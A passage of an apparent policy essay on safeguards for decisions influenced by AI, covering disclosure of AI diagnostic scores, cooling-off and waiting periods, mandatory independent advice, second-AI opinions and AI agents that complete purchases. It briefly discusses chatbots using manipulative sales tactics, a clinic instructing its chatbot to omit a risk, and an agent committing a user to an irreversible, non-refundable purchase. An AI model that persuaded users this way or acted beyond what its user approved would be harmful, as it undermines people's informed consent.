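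None of these rules clearly requires anyone to tell Daniel that the radiologist thought the nodule was harmless before she saw the score. Knowing this would help him most, because he could then decide what kind of second opinion to get. In the earlier example, where having the operation at once was worth 2, waiting for a second doctor who judges independently and is right 90% of the time is worth 4. But if the second doctor always goes along with the same software's score, the patient has the operation anyway and loses 1 by waiting, so waiting is worth only 1. A patient who doesn't know about the software can't tell which kind of second opinion he is getting.

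Daniel's surgeon may not know either, if the radiologist's report says only "probable cancer". A duty that falls on the surgeon alone would therefore not ensure that Daniel is told. Radiologists could record their own opinion before opening the software and note any change afterwards. The surgeon could then tell Daniel that the software and the radiologist initially disagreed, how reliable the software is for patients like him, and that another radiologist could read the scan without seeing the score. This would take about a minute. If the radiologist and the software had agreed from the start, the AI would matter much less to his decision, and a brief mention would be enough.

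The same facts matter if the doctors overrule the AI. Suppose the software had rated the nodule harmless and the radiologist had diagnosed cancer. Daniel would have just as much reason to want another opinion, but his doctors might be reluctant to tell him about the disagreement. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That gives doctors a reason to follow the software, or to keep quiet when they don't. If they told Daniel about the disagreement before he decided, he could still claim that they had misread the scan, but not that they had hidden the software's answer.

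## Do waiting periods and cancellation rights protect people?

The term "cooling-off period" covers both waiting periods, which delay an act, and cancellation rights, which let a person withdraw from a contract for a limited time after making it. A cancellation right can undo a bad bargain but not an irreversible act. If Daniel regretted his operation the next morning, cancelling the contract might get him a refund, but it would not restore the lobe of his lung. Of the two protections, only a waiting period can help a person avoid an irreversible act they would regret.

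Some transactions look easier to cancel than they are. In Britain, a saver who moves a guaranteed pension into a personal one usually has thirty days to cancel the new contract. But her old scheme doesn't have to take her back, so she could lose the guarantee even if she cancels in time.

Helen can withdraw her consent at any point before surgery, so a waiting period would only give her more time to use a right she already has. Whether the extra time would protect her depends on how people use such time, and the longest record of that comes from shopping.

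### From a delay to a right to cancel

Britain's Hire Purchase Act 1964 gave people who signed hire-purchase agreements away from business premises a few days to cancel. The official committee that had suggested the idea found it "novel and not inherently attractive" to let one side cancel a bargain, but wanted to protect gullible buyers from unscrupulous salesmen (quoted in Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*).

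American states began copying the law in 1965, mainly to deal with door-to-door selling. The salesmen used tactics that a company could easily train a chatbot to use. One script for selling encyclopedias had the salesman open with "I'm not a salesman so please don't be alarmed" and later describe the cost as nine cents a day. The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, later required door-to-door sellers to tell customers that they could cancel purchases of more than $25 within three business days.

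For loans secured on a person's home, Congress nearly chose a waiting period instead. In 1968, the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the deal. When negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text, they replaced this with a right to cancel in the three business days afterwards, and their report gave no reason. For a loan the change does limited harm, because cancelling it frees the house. If Congress had made the same change to a rule about surgery, it would have removed the protection altogether. (Since 2015, most American mortgage lenders have also had to send borrowers the final terms three business days before closing.)

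In the European Union, consumers who buy online, by phone or on their doorstep generally have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. If the seller doesn't tell them about this right, they have up to a year longer. Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function that is easy to find throughout the withdrawal period, so cancelling should take little more effort than buying.

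The same reform covers automated selling of financial services. A customer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool can ask to speak to a human before signing. If a firm supplies the required information less than a day before the customer is bound, it must remind them a few days later that they have a right to withdraw. But EU withdrawal rights exclude the choices in which a mistake would be hardest to repair. The general right doesn't cover healthcare, so Helen couldn't use it against a clinic. It also doesn't cover investments whose price moves with the market, since buyers could otherwise wait two weeks and return only the ones that had fallen.

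### Why few cancellations prove little

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors and some gyms, to find out whether Americans used their three-day right to cancel. Of these, 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of the 155 said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did.

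Sellers who told customers about their right to cancel aloud as well as in writing reported more cancellations. Among them, 27% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 53% of those who relied on the written notice. The difference is plausible, since few people read what they sign, and one seller admitted not mentioning the right because doing so might "induce a cancellation". Sovern concludes that the law should require both spoken and written notice.

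The survey can't show how much of the difference came from telling buyers about the right aloud, though. Sellers chose whether to mention it, and one said he brought it up when a customer was hesitating. Such customers might have cancelled more often anyway. The percentages are also shares of sellers, not buyers. If 2% of buyers cancel, a contractor with 20 customers has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing a cancellation.

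Even an exact cancellation rate wouldn't show how well the law protects buyers. If 20 of every 100 buyers regret a purchase and only one of them cancels, the rate is 1% and the law has failed 19 of the 20 people who needed it. The rate is also 1% if only one buyer in 100 has regrets and that buyer cancels, but then the law has failed nobody. A low rate could also be a sign of success, if the threat of cancellation had made sellers behave better. Sovern doubts this, because a threat that buyers hardly ever carry out shouldn't worry a seller much.

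Older evidence that he collects supports both of the other explanations. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, none of the buyers had used the three-day right, and 78% were very satisfied with what they had bought. However, of 68 buyers who complained to Michigan's consumer council about door-to-door sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within the three days, even though all of them were unhappy enough to complain to an official body.

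One reason is that about 82% of the buyers in the 1981 survey received their goods after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel before they had learned anything about the product. Waiting has option value only if people learn something useful before the period ends. Among the few dissatisfied buyers who did nothing, some thought complaining would be pointless or too much trouble, and some didn't want to offend the salesperson.

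Another reason is that people tend to value things more once they own them. When researchers gave mugs to some people and chocolate bars to others, about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. People also tend to leave things as they are and to discount evidence that they have chosen badly. Shoppers who buy because they can always cancel may therefore be wrong about what they will do later. A salesman can exploit this by mentioning the right to cancel at the start, and an AI persuader could do the same. "You have 14 days to change your mind" is true, but it makes checking beforehand seem less important.

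In the earlier example, acting at once was worth 5.2 when a bad result could be undone for a total loss of 2, slightly more than the 5 from checking first. Suppose the choice is now a purchase that the buyer can cancel on the same terms, but she would cancel a bad one only with probability *r*. Buying at once is then worth 2 + 3.2*r*. If *r* is one in 20, that is 2.16, barely more than the 2 it would be worth with no right to cancel. Buying at once is worth as much as checking first only if *r* is at least about 0.94.

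Cancellation rights can be worth keeping even if they help few people, since more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right had cost them little or nothing. But these rights are a poor substitute for care before an irreversible choice.

### Twenty-four hours before buying crypto

Since October 2023, Britain has required firms promoting cryptoassets such as Bitcoin to make new customers wait at least 24 hours before showing them an offer they can act on. Firms could ask to delay complying until January 2024. They must also show customers a warning that includes the customer's name. Customers must state which category of investor they belong to and pass a test of whether they understand the risks. Those in the ordinary category must agree to keep high-risk investments to 10% of their net assets.

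What happens after the 24 hours may matter more than the length of the wait. The firm must ask the customer whether to go on or leave, and give both options equal prominence. A customer who does nothing has not invested, whereas under a cancellation right that customer would have bought the product. The habits that stop people from cancelling should therefore make this delay more protective than a cancellation right, although some people who did want to invest will never come back.

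Firms have an obvious reason to weaken the 24-hour waiting period. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, reviewed a sample of firms for *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024). All of them imposed the wait, but several didn't clearly offer customers the chance to leave, or made leaving less prominent than continuing. Some didn't explain the wait, which could make it look like a technical fault. Others let customers deposit money during the wait without explaining the fee they would pay to withdraw it if they changed their minds.

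The review was about compliance, so it doesn't show how many customers left after the one-day wait. The wait also applies only to people who are new to a firm. A customer who waits a day before buying £50 of Bitcoin can later put in £5,000 without waiting again, even though losing the larger sum could hurt her more.

The FCA will supervise crypto firms much more fully from October 2027, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes landmark crypto rules* (2026). Until then, it oversees only their promotions and their controls on money laundering. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Final rules for new UK crypto regime* (2026), adds that the new definition of restricted mass market investments, which the 24-hour rule applies to, will exclude certain stablecoins. These are cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value, and the FCA considers them less risky.

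### Do small obstacles make people think?

Before writing these rules, the FCA ran three online experiments on "positive frictions", steps that slow people down so that they reflect. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) summarises all three.

| Experiment | Participants | What helped | What added little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk warnings | 6,618 | Clear, prominent warnings that investors could lose everything | Any one wording over the others |
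| Steps before investing | 4,008 | A short summary of the risks | Tick boxes, typed answers and a personalised pop-up |
| Declaring oneself eligible | 8,094 | Choosing which criterion one met and typing in evidence | Simpler text, a time delay and an extra page about risks |

The middle experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that obstacles make people think. Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, had participants use a mock crowdfunding website. A question-and-answer summary improved their understanding of the risks. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, also making them tick boxes or type in how much they were prepared to lose improved it no further. The summary may already have made people stop and think, but the simpler explanation is that people need facts to think about, which a tick box doesn't provide.

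In the last experiment, participants had to decide whether to declare themselves wealthy or experienced enough for a very risky investment. A separate survey suggested that about 16% of them qualified, but more than half declared that they did when given the standard form. Asking for evidence lowered that share, though it stayed well above 16%. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the request worked partly by making people less comfortable lying. It may also have worked by being a nuisance, which would deter busy people as readily as careless ones. Of those asked for evidence, 23% dropped out, and nobody knows how many of them were eligible.

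This experiment is very weak evidence against a delay of a day, in which an investor could sleep, talk to a friend or look up what happened to the last people who bought the product. Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues (2022) explain in *To certify or not to certify* that the delay lasted 15 seconds. They also tested it only in addition to the tick boxes, the evidence and the simpler text, which had already put off many of the people it might have influenced, and nobody was risking any money.

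### Are delayed decisions more respected?

A choice made after time to think seems to deserve more respect than one made on the spot. If people believed this, lawmakers could let adults take greater risks as long as they waited first. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested this idea on a representative sample of 2,702 Americans.

Each participant made rules for another person, who would see 25 boxes. Every box the person opened was worth $20, except one that wiped out all the winnings. On average, opening 12 or 13 boxes pays best. The rule-makers could limit how many boxes the person could open. Some learned that the person would decide at once, and others that the person would have a day to think.

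The extra day made no difference to the limits. Rule-makers allowed 17.4 boxes on average when the person decided at once and 17.7 after a day's delay, and Grossmann's analysis rules out all but a tiny effect. Yet they expected the average person to open fewer boxes after a delay, about 11.1 instead of 12.2, and considered the lower number more sensible.

Another group could impose the one-day wait in addition to a limit. About 39% did, and their limits were as strict as those set by people who didn't. Grossmann suggests that people see the two rules as protecting different people. A delay might help someone who is slightly too bold, but only a limit can stop someone who wants to open 24 boxes. If that is right, a waiting period for AI-advised choices would probably be added to other restrictions rather than replace them.

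The experiment measured people's opinions of delays rather than the effects of delays. The rule-makers also paid nothing to add a second restriction, and a game with boxes doesn't provoke the fear or excitement that waiting periods are meant to calm.

An experiment in Tanzania suggests that where the delay falls matters too. In *Time Delay and Investment Decisions*, Nikolov (2019) asked 350 people to make a binding plan to divide 2,000 shillings, a little over a dollar, between a safe option and a gamble that paid either five times the stake or nothing. They carried out the plan one to four weeks later. Each extra week of delay raised the amount people gambled by about 3% of the total, even though everyone received the proceeds on the same date.

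These people couldn't change their plans, so the gap gave them no chance to cool off. The experiment does suggest that people may commit more boldly to something that still seems far away. If Helen signed a binding contract today for an operation next month, the month's delay might make it easier for her to sign. A waiting period should therefore come before she commits, or end with her deciding again.

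### Delays before guns, surgery and death

The best evidence that a delay can save lives comes from American gun laws. Several states make buyers wait some days before collecting a handgun. In 2017, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared gun deaths across states between 1970 and 2014, as states adopted and repealed these laws. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. They found a similar drop in homicides in the 1990s alone, when a federal law temporarily imposed a wait of up to five days on states that hadn't chosen one. That makes it less likely that the states with waiting periods were becoming safer for other reasons.

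Griffin Edwards and colleagues found smaller effects in a 2018 study of the years 1990 to 2013. Delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5%, without a significant rise in suicides by other means, but had no clear effect on homicide. In both studies delays prevented some suicides, but the findings on homicide differ.

A waiting period for handgun purchases is unusually well suited to preventing suicide, because suicidal crises can be very short. In an Austrian study of people who had survived a suicide attempt, nearly half said they had first thought of that attempt no more than ten minutes before making it. The impulse often passes by itself, so the wait can help even if the buyer doesn't learn anything or weigh any reasons. Someone who wants a handgun for another purpose usually loses only a few days.

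In medicine, waiting periods can do much more harm. Since the late 1970s, the United States has required a delay before sterilisations paid for by Medicaid, its public insurance for people on low incomes. A patient must sign a consent form at least 30 days before the operation and no more than 180 days before it. The wait can be as short as 72 hours if she gives birth early or needs emergency abdominal surgery. The government had good reason to act. In 1973, a federally funded clinic in Alabama had sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who couldn't read, had signed a paper with an X, thinking it allowed contraceptive injections.

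A month's wait before sterilisation makes it harder for a doctor to get a signature from a woman who is in labour or afraid of losing her benefits. But many women want the operation straight after giving birth, when they are already in hospital. If a woman signs too late, or nobody can find the form, she must come back, and by then she may have no childcare or insurance. At one Texas hospital, researchers followed women who had asked for sterilisation after childbirth but not received it, sometimes because of problems with the form. Nearly half were pregnant again within a year, about twice the rate among women who hadn't asked.

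The federal rule doesn't apply to women with private insurance, who can decide on the day of the operation. It therefore delays the people whom doctors once abused and makes it harder for them to get the operation they want. The wait also doesn't ensure that they understand the operation. Some people still think it is reversible after reviewing the federal form, and a thirty-day wait won't correct that mistake if nobody notices it.

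Waiting periods for abortion have a different history, because many of their supporters want fewer abortions, whatever the patient decides. In Utah, where the law required 72 hours, Sarah Roberts and colleagues reached 309 women three weeks after their first appointment. By then, 86% had had the abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. The wait may have helped some of that 8% decide, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway. The wait lasted eight days on average, rather than three, because women had to find another appointment.

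Waiting periods can push abortions later in pregnancy, when they cost more and carry higher risks, though serious complications remain rare. In 2015, Tennessee, which has since banned nearly all abortions, began to require an extra visit at least 48 hours before the procedure. The economists Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres estimated that this raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by more than half. For most of the women affected, the law delayed an abortion they had already decided to have.

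Canada's 2016 assisted dying law required ten clear days between a patient's written request and their death, unless the patient was about to die or lose the capacity to consent. Patients had to be able to confirm their consent at the end. Doctors and nurses told the government that some patients refused pain relief during the ten days because they feared it would leave them too confused to confirm. In 2021, Parliament abolished the waiting period for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Most had thought about their request for a long time before signing it, so the delay did little but prolong their suffering.

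The same reform introduced a longer waiting period for people who aren't near death. At least 90 days must normally pass between the start of the first assessment and the procedure. Assessors can use this time to look into treatments and support that the person may not have tried. Parliament thus replaced a delay for patients who had nothing left to find out with a longer one for patients who still had something to learn and more life to lose.

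These cases suggest that a delay is worth imposing if the wish often passes quickly or new information will arrive, and if the option will still be available afterwards. Handgun purchases meet these conditions because the impulse is short and the buyer can still buy the gun a week later. A woman seeking an abortion in her eleventh week of pregnancy may lose that option if she has to wait.

### Waiting for persuasion to fade

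Influence from an AI also fades, which seems a good argument for a delay. In the earlier example, a 14-point shift raised a patient's confidence from 0.80 to 0.94, and she no longer wanted a second opinion once it passed 0.90. If her confidence fell back to 0.90 or below before she could act, she would want one again. She wouldn't have to realise that the AI had influenced her, which is an advantage over a warning label.

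Perhaps no study has measured how much of the influence remains after one day or three, the delays that laws most often use, but the table gives rough estimates. It assumes that the influence fades at a constant rate. The faster of its two rates leaves 60% after three weeks, as in the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the slower one leaves 15% after seven and a half months, roughly as in Hackenburg's policy debates.

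| Delay | Patient's confidence at the three-week study's rate | Patient's confidence at the slower, long-term rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 day | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3 days | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 14 days | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 30 days | 0.87 | 0.91 |

On these assumptions, neither Britain's 24 hours nor America's three days would help her. She would drop below 0.90 after about two weeks at the faster rate and about 40 days at the slower one. French law requires cosmetic surgeons to wait 15 days after giving a patient a detailed quotation, which would be just long enough at the faster rate. A patient who started at 0.85 would need about six weeks.

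The assumption of a constant rate may be too pessimistic. People usually forget fastest at first, and the two studies fit that pattern, since the influence faded faster over three weeks than over many months. If the patient lost just under 30% of the shift overnight, a single day would be enough. Researchers could easily check this by asking the same questions again the next morning. But both studies measured political or social opinions, and a hope of walking without pain may last longer than an opinion about social media.

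Even if the patient's estimate returned all the way to 0.80, it would still be too high, because her true chance in the example is 0.6. The delay would only restore her wish to check. If she then had no one to ask, or asked the chatbot that had persuaded her, the delay wouldn't have helped her. Meanwhile, her knees could get worse, or the surgeon's free slot could go to someone else.

The greatest difficulty is that the chatbot remains available during the waiting period. The law on door-to-door sales assumed that buyers would recover from the salesman's influence once he had left. Hackenburg's participants had a single conversation, and months passed before anyone asked them again. But Helen could use her chatbot every day of a waiting period. If she had doubts on the tenth day, she would probably take them to the chatbot first, and one convincing answer could restore most of her confidence.

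A law could make a clinic's own chatbot stop promoting surgery during the wait, while still letting it answer questions about appointments and risks. A regulator could inspect its messages. The FCA already approves of firms that show customers a plain countdown without pressuring them, so a ban on "only six hours left to secure your place" would be a small step. A general-purpose chatbot that Helen uses for everything else would be much harder to regulate. Nobody has told it to sell her an operation, and she may have good reasons to consult it. But if it tends to agree with her, two weeks of talking to it could leave her more certain than she was on the third evening.

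## Does mandatory independent advice protect people?

During a waiting period, Helen needs someone to consult other than the chatbot that persuaded her. For a few serious financial decisions, the law already requires or strongly encourages people to see another adviser before they commit. Some of these rules are decades old, and they have had mixed results.

### The bank, the wife and the solicitor

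When a bank lends to a business owner, it often wants his home as security. If his wife owns part of the home, she has to agree. If he bullied or misled her into agreeing, she can have the deal set aside against him for undue influence or misrepresentation, but the bank may have known nothing about it. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals of this kind and set out what a bank must do to keep its security.

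The bank must follow the procedure whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if nothing suggests that he pressured her. The same applies to husbands, unmarried partners and anyone else whose relationship with the borrower isn't commercial. The bank has to take four steps:

1. It writes to the wife directly and asks her to name a solicitor, who may be her husband's. It explains that this solicitor must confirm in writing that he has advised her, so that she can't later dispute that the documents bind her. It then waits for her reply.
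2. It sends the solicitor the husband's financial details, including what he already owes and the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan. If the husband won't allow this, the deal can't go ahead.
3. If it suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it tells the solicitor why.
4. It obtains the solicitor's written confirmation.

The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband. He first warns her that the bank will rely on his involvement if she later claims that she didn't understand the deal or that her husband forced her into it. He then explains in plain language how much she would be liable for, that she could lose her home and go bankrupt, and that the bank might increase the loan without asking her. They discuss what she can afford and whether the couple have other assets. He tells her the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants to go ahead or wants him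 to negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on her liability. He can't confirm anything to the bank without her permission.

The solicitor can't veto the deal either. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, thought a wife was entitled to make a financially unwise decision for her own reasons. The solicitor must refuse to act only if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

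This procedure does more to help a wife understand the transaction than to ensure she decides freely. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction while still under someone else's influence, and he thought solicitors were poorly placed to detect it. He also called the quality of the legal advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Yet he let one solicitor advise both spouses, mainly because a separate one would cost more. If the solicitor advises her badly, the bank can usually still rely on his confirmation, so she may lose her home even though she can sue him.

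*Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a loan that was only partly for one partner's debts. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable and owned a mortgage-free house worth about £600,000 when she met Nicholas Bishop, a builder. He persuaded her to exchange the house and her savings for one he was still building, which they then mortgaged together. The same solicitor acted for both of them and the bank. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan, just over a tenth, would pay off Bishop's car loan and credit card. The lower courts thought this too little to require the procedure, but the Supreme Court held that anything more than a trivial amount does.

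The procedure wouldn't help a saver whom a chatbot persuaded to give up her own pension, because she isn't guaranteeing anyone's debts. Its trigger is simple, since a bank can see from the paperwork that a wife is guaranteeing a loan. A similarly simple trigger would be useful in chatbot cases, because neither a bank nor a clinic can see what happened in a private conversation at home.

### Compulsory advice and the steelworkers

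A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. Since 2015, British savers who want to exchange one worth more than £30,000 for a pot of investments have had to take advice from a regulated adviser first, though they don't have to follow it. According to the FCA's *Pension transfer advice* (2020), nearly 235,000 people took this advice between April 2015 and September 2018. More than 170,000 of them transferred, including over 9,500 who did so against the advice. The FCA thinks most people should keep their guaranteed pension, but advisers recommended a transfer in 69% of cases.

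Most firms charged a contingent fee, which the client paid only if the transfer went ahead. The FCA said that fees close to £10,000 were not unusual. An adviser who spent days on a case and advised the client not to transfer would earn nothing. The client might hardly notice the fee, because it came out of the transferred pension.

The worst failure involved the British Steel Pension Scheme. When the scheme was restructured in 2017, members had less than twelve weeks to choose between a new, less generous scheme and the Pension Protection Fund, which takes over failing schemes. They could also transfer out. Some advisers looked for clients outside the meetings where members went to learn about their options. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) quotes one member who later said an adviser "took advantage of my fears".

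About 7,700 members transferred out after taking advice. The FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice* (2022) estimated that 46% of these transfers were unsuitable, compared with 17% of other pension transfers at higher-risk firms. A later count found 3,958 cases of unsuitable advice, or about 51%. Only around 10% of the members who took advice had complained by 2022. Many may not have suspected anything, since they had done what the law required and followed a regulated professional's recommendation.

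The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against Britain's financial regulators, concluded that the FCA had known about the danger of contingent fees and failed to act in time. The FCA disagrees, and says it had no "actionable intelligence" about the British Steel advice until November 2017. Other problems were the short deadline, lower qualification requirements for advisers than the FCA later introduced, and small firms' ability to take on hundreds of cases without the capital to pay for their mistakes.

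By September 2024, 1,870 members had received compensation offers totalling £106 million, or about £57,000 each. Another 1,744 had received unsuitable advice but no offer, because buying a guaranteed income had become cheaper and the official calculation showed no loss. The Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report* says that the steelworkers still aren't in the position they would have been in if they had stayed.

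### After the fee ban

Since October 2020, advisers have had to charge the same amount whether or not they recommend a transfer, except for some people, such as those who are seriously ill or in financial hardship and couldn't otherwise pay. Before they finish, advisers must also get evidence that the client understands the risks.

There was good reason to suspect that contingent fees influenced advice. Pensions Age's *FOI request highlights impact of contingent charging on DB pension transfers* reports that 68% of clients at firms that used contingent fees transferred their pensions, compared with 28% at firms that didn't. Part of the difference could be because people who already wanted to transfer preferred to pay from the transferred money.

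Advice and transfers both fell after the ban. Financial Planning Today's *FCA DB transfers fell after contingent charging ban* gives 40,701 cases of advice in 2020–21 and 9,239 in 2023–24, when 3,981 people transferred. But interest rates had also risen, which reduced the sums on offer. Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025), in *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, estimated for the FCA that by September 2022 the ban had reduced the number of firms giving this advice by 195, though they didn't consider the result conclusive. Fees didn't fall, although the FCA had hoped they would. People whose advisers recommended a transfer were paying about £6,900 just before the ban and £7,100 two years later.

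Bridger and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice had become more suitable, because the FCA judged that too costly for firms. Far fewer people now give up guaranteed pensions, so it remains unclear only whether the right people do. Some who would benefit from a transfer may no longer be able to find or afford an adviser.

### Counselling before a reverse mortgage

A reverse mortgage lets an older homeowner borrow against a house without making monthly repayments. The debt grows until the owner dies, sells or moves out. Americans who want the main government-insured version must first talk to an approved counsellor, who can't have ties to the lender or take money from it. The counsellor explains the costs and alternatives, and asks ten questions to check the homeowner's understanding. A homeowner who answers fewer than five correctly may need another session before getting the certificate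 the lender requires.

This design avoids the conflict of interest in British pension advice, but counsellors can still leave things out. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its staff had posed as homeowners in 15 counselling sessions. None of the counsellors covered every required topic, and seven omitted required information about alternatives. By February 2012, 9.4% of reverse-mortgage borrowers were at risk of losing their homes because they hadn't paid property taxes or insurance, which the loan required them to pay. In 2015, the government began requiring lenders to check whether applicants could afford these bills. This check protects even applicants who forget what the counsellor told them.

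These figures don't show how counselling changes people's choices, because some homeowners who drop out after a session would have done so anyway, and perhaps no experiment has measured how many. The best evidence comes from ordinary mortgages. In late 2006, Illinois made high-risk borrowers in ten Chicago postcodes show their loan offers to a counsellor. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared these areas with similar ones nearby. Lending fell by about half, largely because lenders that specialised in risky loans left. Some borrowers chose safer loans to avoid the counselling. Counselled borrowers with poor credit defaulted at a rate about 4.5 percentage points lower than similar borrowers elsewhere.

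The researchers attributed the lower default rate mainly to lenders knowing an outsider would see their offers, and less to borrowers renegotiating after counselling. Independent review can therefore protect people even if they learn little from it. Similarly, a clinic might restrain its chatbot if it knew an outside doctor would read the conversations before any operation. But the Illinois programme also cut off credit to some borrowers who could have repaid their loans.

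### The right to reach a human in the EU

EU Directive 2023/2673, which made it easier to cancel contracts online, also gave customers the right to ask for a human when a financial firm sells to them remotely through a chatbot or a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments. The right now applies through each country's own legislation. Customers can use it before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human must speak the language in which the firm gave the customer the required information.

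The firm must explain the contract free of charge so that she can judge whether it suits her needs and finances. The explanation must include the contract's main features and its effects on her, such as what will happen if she misses a payment. The human must be able to give this explanation, but doesn't have to recommend the best product, check that she has understood or ask whether the chatbot pressured her.

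The human also works for the seller and may have a sales target. An employee might notice confusion or fear that a chatbot would miss, but the customer has to ask for the human, and someone the chatbot has fully convinced has little reason to. The directive also gives way to other EU laws with their own rules on explaining particular financial products, so some investment customers may have to rely on those instead.

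### Could a second AI be the independent adviser?

Lord Nicholls let spouses share a solicitor largely because a second one was expensive. A second AI would cost almost nothing, and Helen could consult it the same evening. Whether it could replace an independent human adviser depends on whose interests it serves, what information it has, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first AI.

An independent adviser would need interests separate from the seller's. Another company's chatbot would usually meet this condition if the company earned nothing from Helen's operation. The chatbot could still advise her badly by agreeing with whatever she already thought. She could reduce that risk by describing her health and asking which treatments to consider, without saying that she had chosen surgery.

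A second AI would also need separate information. If Helen gave it only the clinic chatbot's summary, and the summary left out her singing, it might not warn her about how reflux could affect her voice. The *Etridge* procedure deals with this problem by having the bank send the husband's financial details directly to the solicitor. The second AI would similarly need Helen's medical records and her own account of what matters to her.

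The hardest condition to meet is that the two systems shouldn't make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second one may therefore be needed less often, but it may also help less when the first is wrong.

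In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported another problem. When models graded answers, they favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. Helen should therefore ask the second AI her question before showing it the first one's answer.

The earlier example shows how much shared mistakes could matter. The operation had a 60% chance of suiting the patient, and having it at once was worth 2. Suppose a second AI approves 90% of the operations that would suit her, but also approves a share *c* of those that wouldn't. If consulting it costs nothing and she follows its advice, it is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × *c* × 10, or 5.4 − 4*c*. That is better than acting at once if *c* is below 0.85. An independent doctor who is right 90% of the time and costs her 1 is worth 4, so the AI is better than the doctor only if *c* is below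 0.35. (The 60% that Kim and colleagues found isn't an estimate of *c*, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong.)

A cheap second opinion is therefore well worth having if the patient would otherwise get none, but it could leave her worse off if she uses it instead of seeing a doctor.

| Helen's second adviser | Separate interests? | Separate information? | Different mistakes? |
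|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's chatbot, asked again | No | No | No |
| Another company's chatbot, given only the first one's answer | Yes, if it earns nothing from the operation | No | Only partly |
| Another company's chatbot, given her records and no earlier answer | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Only partly |
| A doctor outside the clinic who examines her | Yes, though surgeons tend to favour surgery | Yes | Mostly, unless the doctor relies on the same AI |

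A second AI would probably be most useful against deliberate persuasion. If the clinic had told its chatbot to leave out reflux, another company's model would have no such instruction and would probably mention it. A second AI would be much less useful if both models had learned the same mistaken claim about the operation from the same medical articles.

Human advisers can also be made to pay for their mistakes. A wife can sue a solicitor who advised her badly, and many steelworkers received compensation for unsuitable advice. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot would probably point to terms saying that its answers aren't professional advice. If a clinic could defend itself by showing that a second AI had approved the operation, Helen might lose her claim against the clinic and have no claim against anyone else.

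AI could be given a more limited role, modelled on British pension rules. Since 2020, advisers have been able to offer a cheaper service called abridged advice. The adviser can only recommend keeping the pension, or say that it is unclear whether a transfer would help and ask whether the client wants full advice. An AI with the same restriction could talk a saver out of a bad transfer, but only a human adviser could recommend transferring. If the AI wrongly told her to keep the pension, she could usually still seek full advice later. The arrangement would be riskier for Helen, because her knees might get worse while she followed a mistaken recommendation to avoid surgery.

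## Has a person consented when an AI agent carries out the decision?

A second adviser can help only someone who still has a decision to make, but an AI agent can complete a purchase before its user has seen what she is buying.

Suppose Ruth, who lives in Massachusetts, has six lower teeth left and wants implants. She tells her AI agent, "Find me an implant package for my lower jaw for under $12,000 and book it." The agent compares four clinics and pays one $11,400 for a non-refundable package. The dentist will pull all six teeth, including two healthy ones, to make room for a fixed bridge.

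### From the instruction to the dentist's chair

Ruth authorizes the agent when she sends the message. The agent makes the important choices afterwards, when it picks the clinic and accepts the terms. She loses her money once the clinic takes the payment, and her healthy teeth some weeks later, when the dentist pulls them.

The agent can carry out only the first of these irreversible steps. The dentist still needs Ruth's consent before touching her teeth, and she can refuse. But if she first hears about the two healthy teeth at the clinic, refusing will cost her $11,400, and someone living on a bus driver's pension may feel she has to go ahead.

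Whether she authorised the purchase depends on how much she left to the agent.

| Permission | What Ruth approves | What the agent decides | Her last chance to stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "Sort out my teeth" | Treatment, clinic, price and terms | Before the agent acts, which may be within seconds |
| Within limits | A maximum price, perhaps a list of clinics and an end date | Everything the limits don't mention | Before the agent finds a match |
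| Approval of the final act | One actual package at its actual price | Which package she sees | When she approves it |

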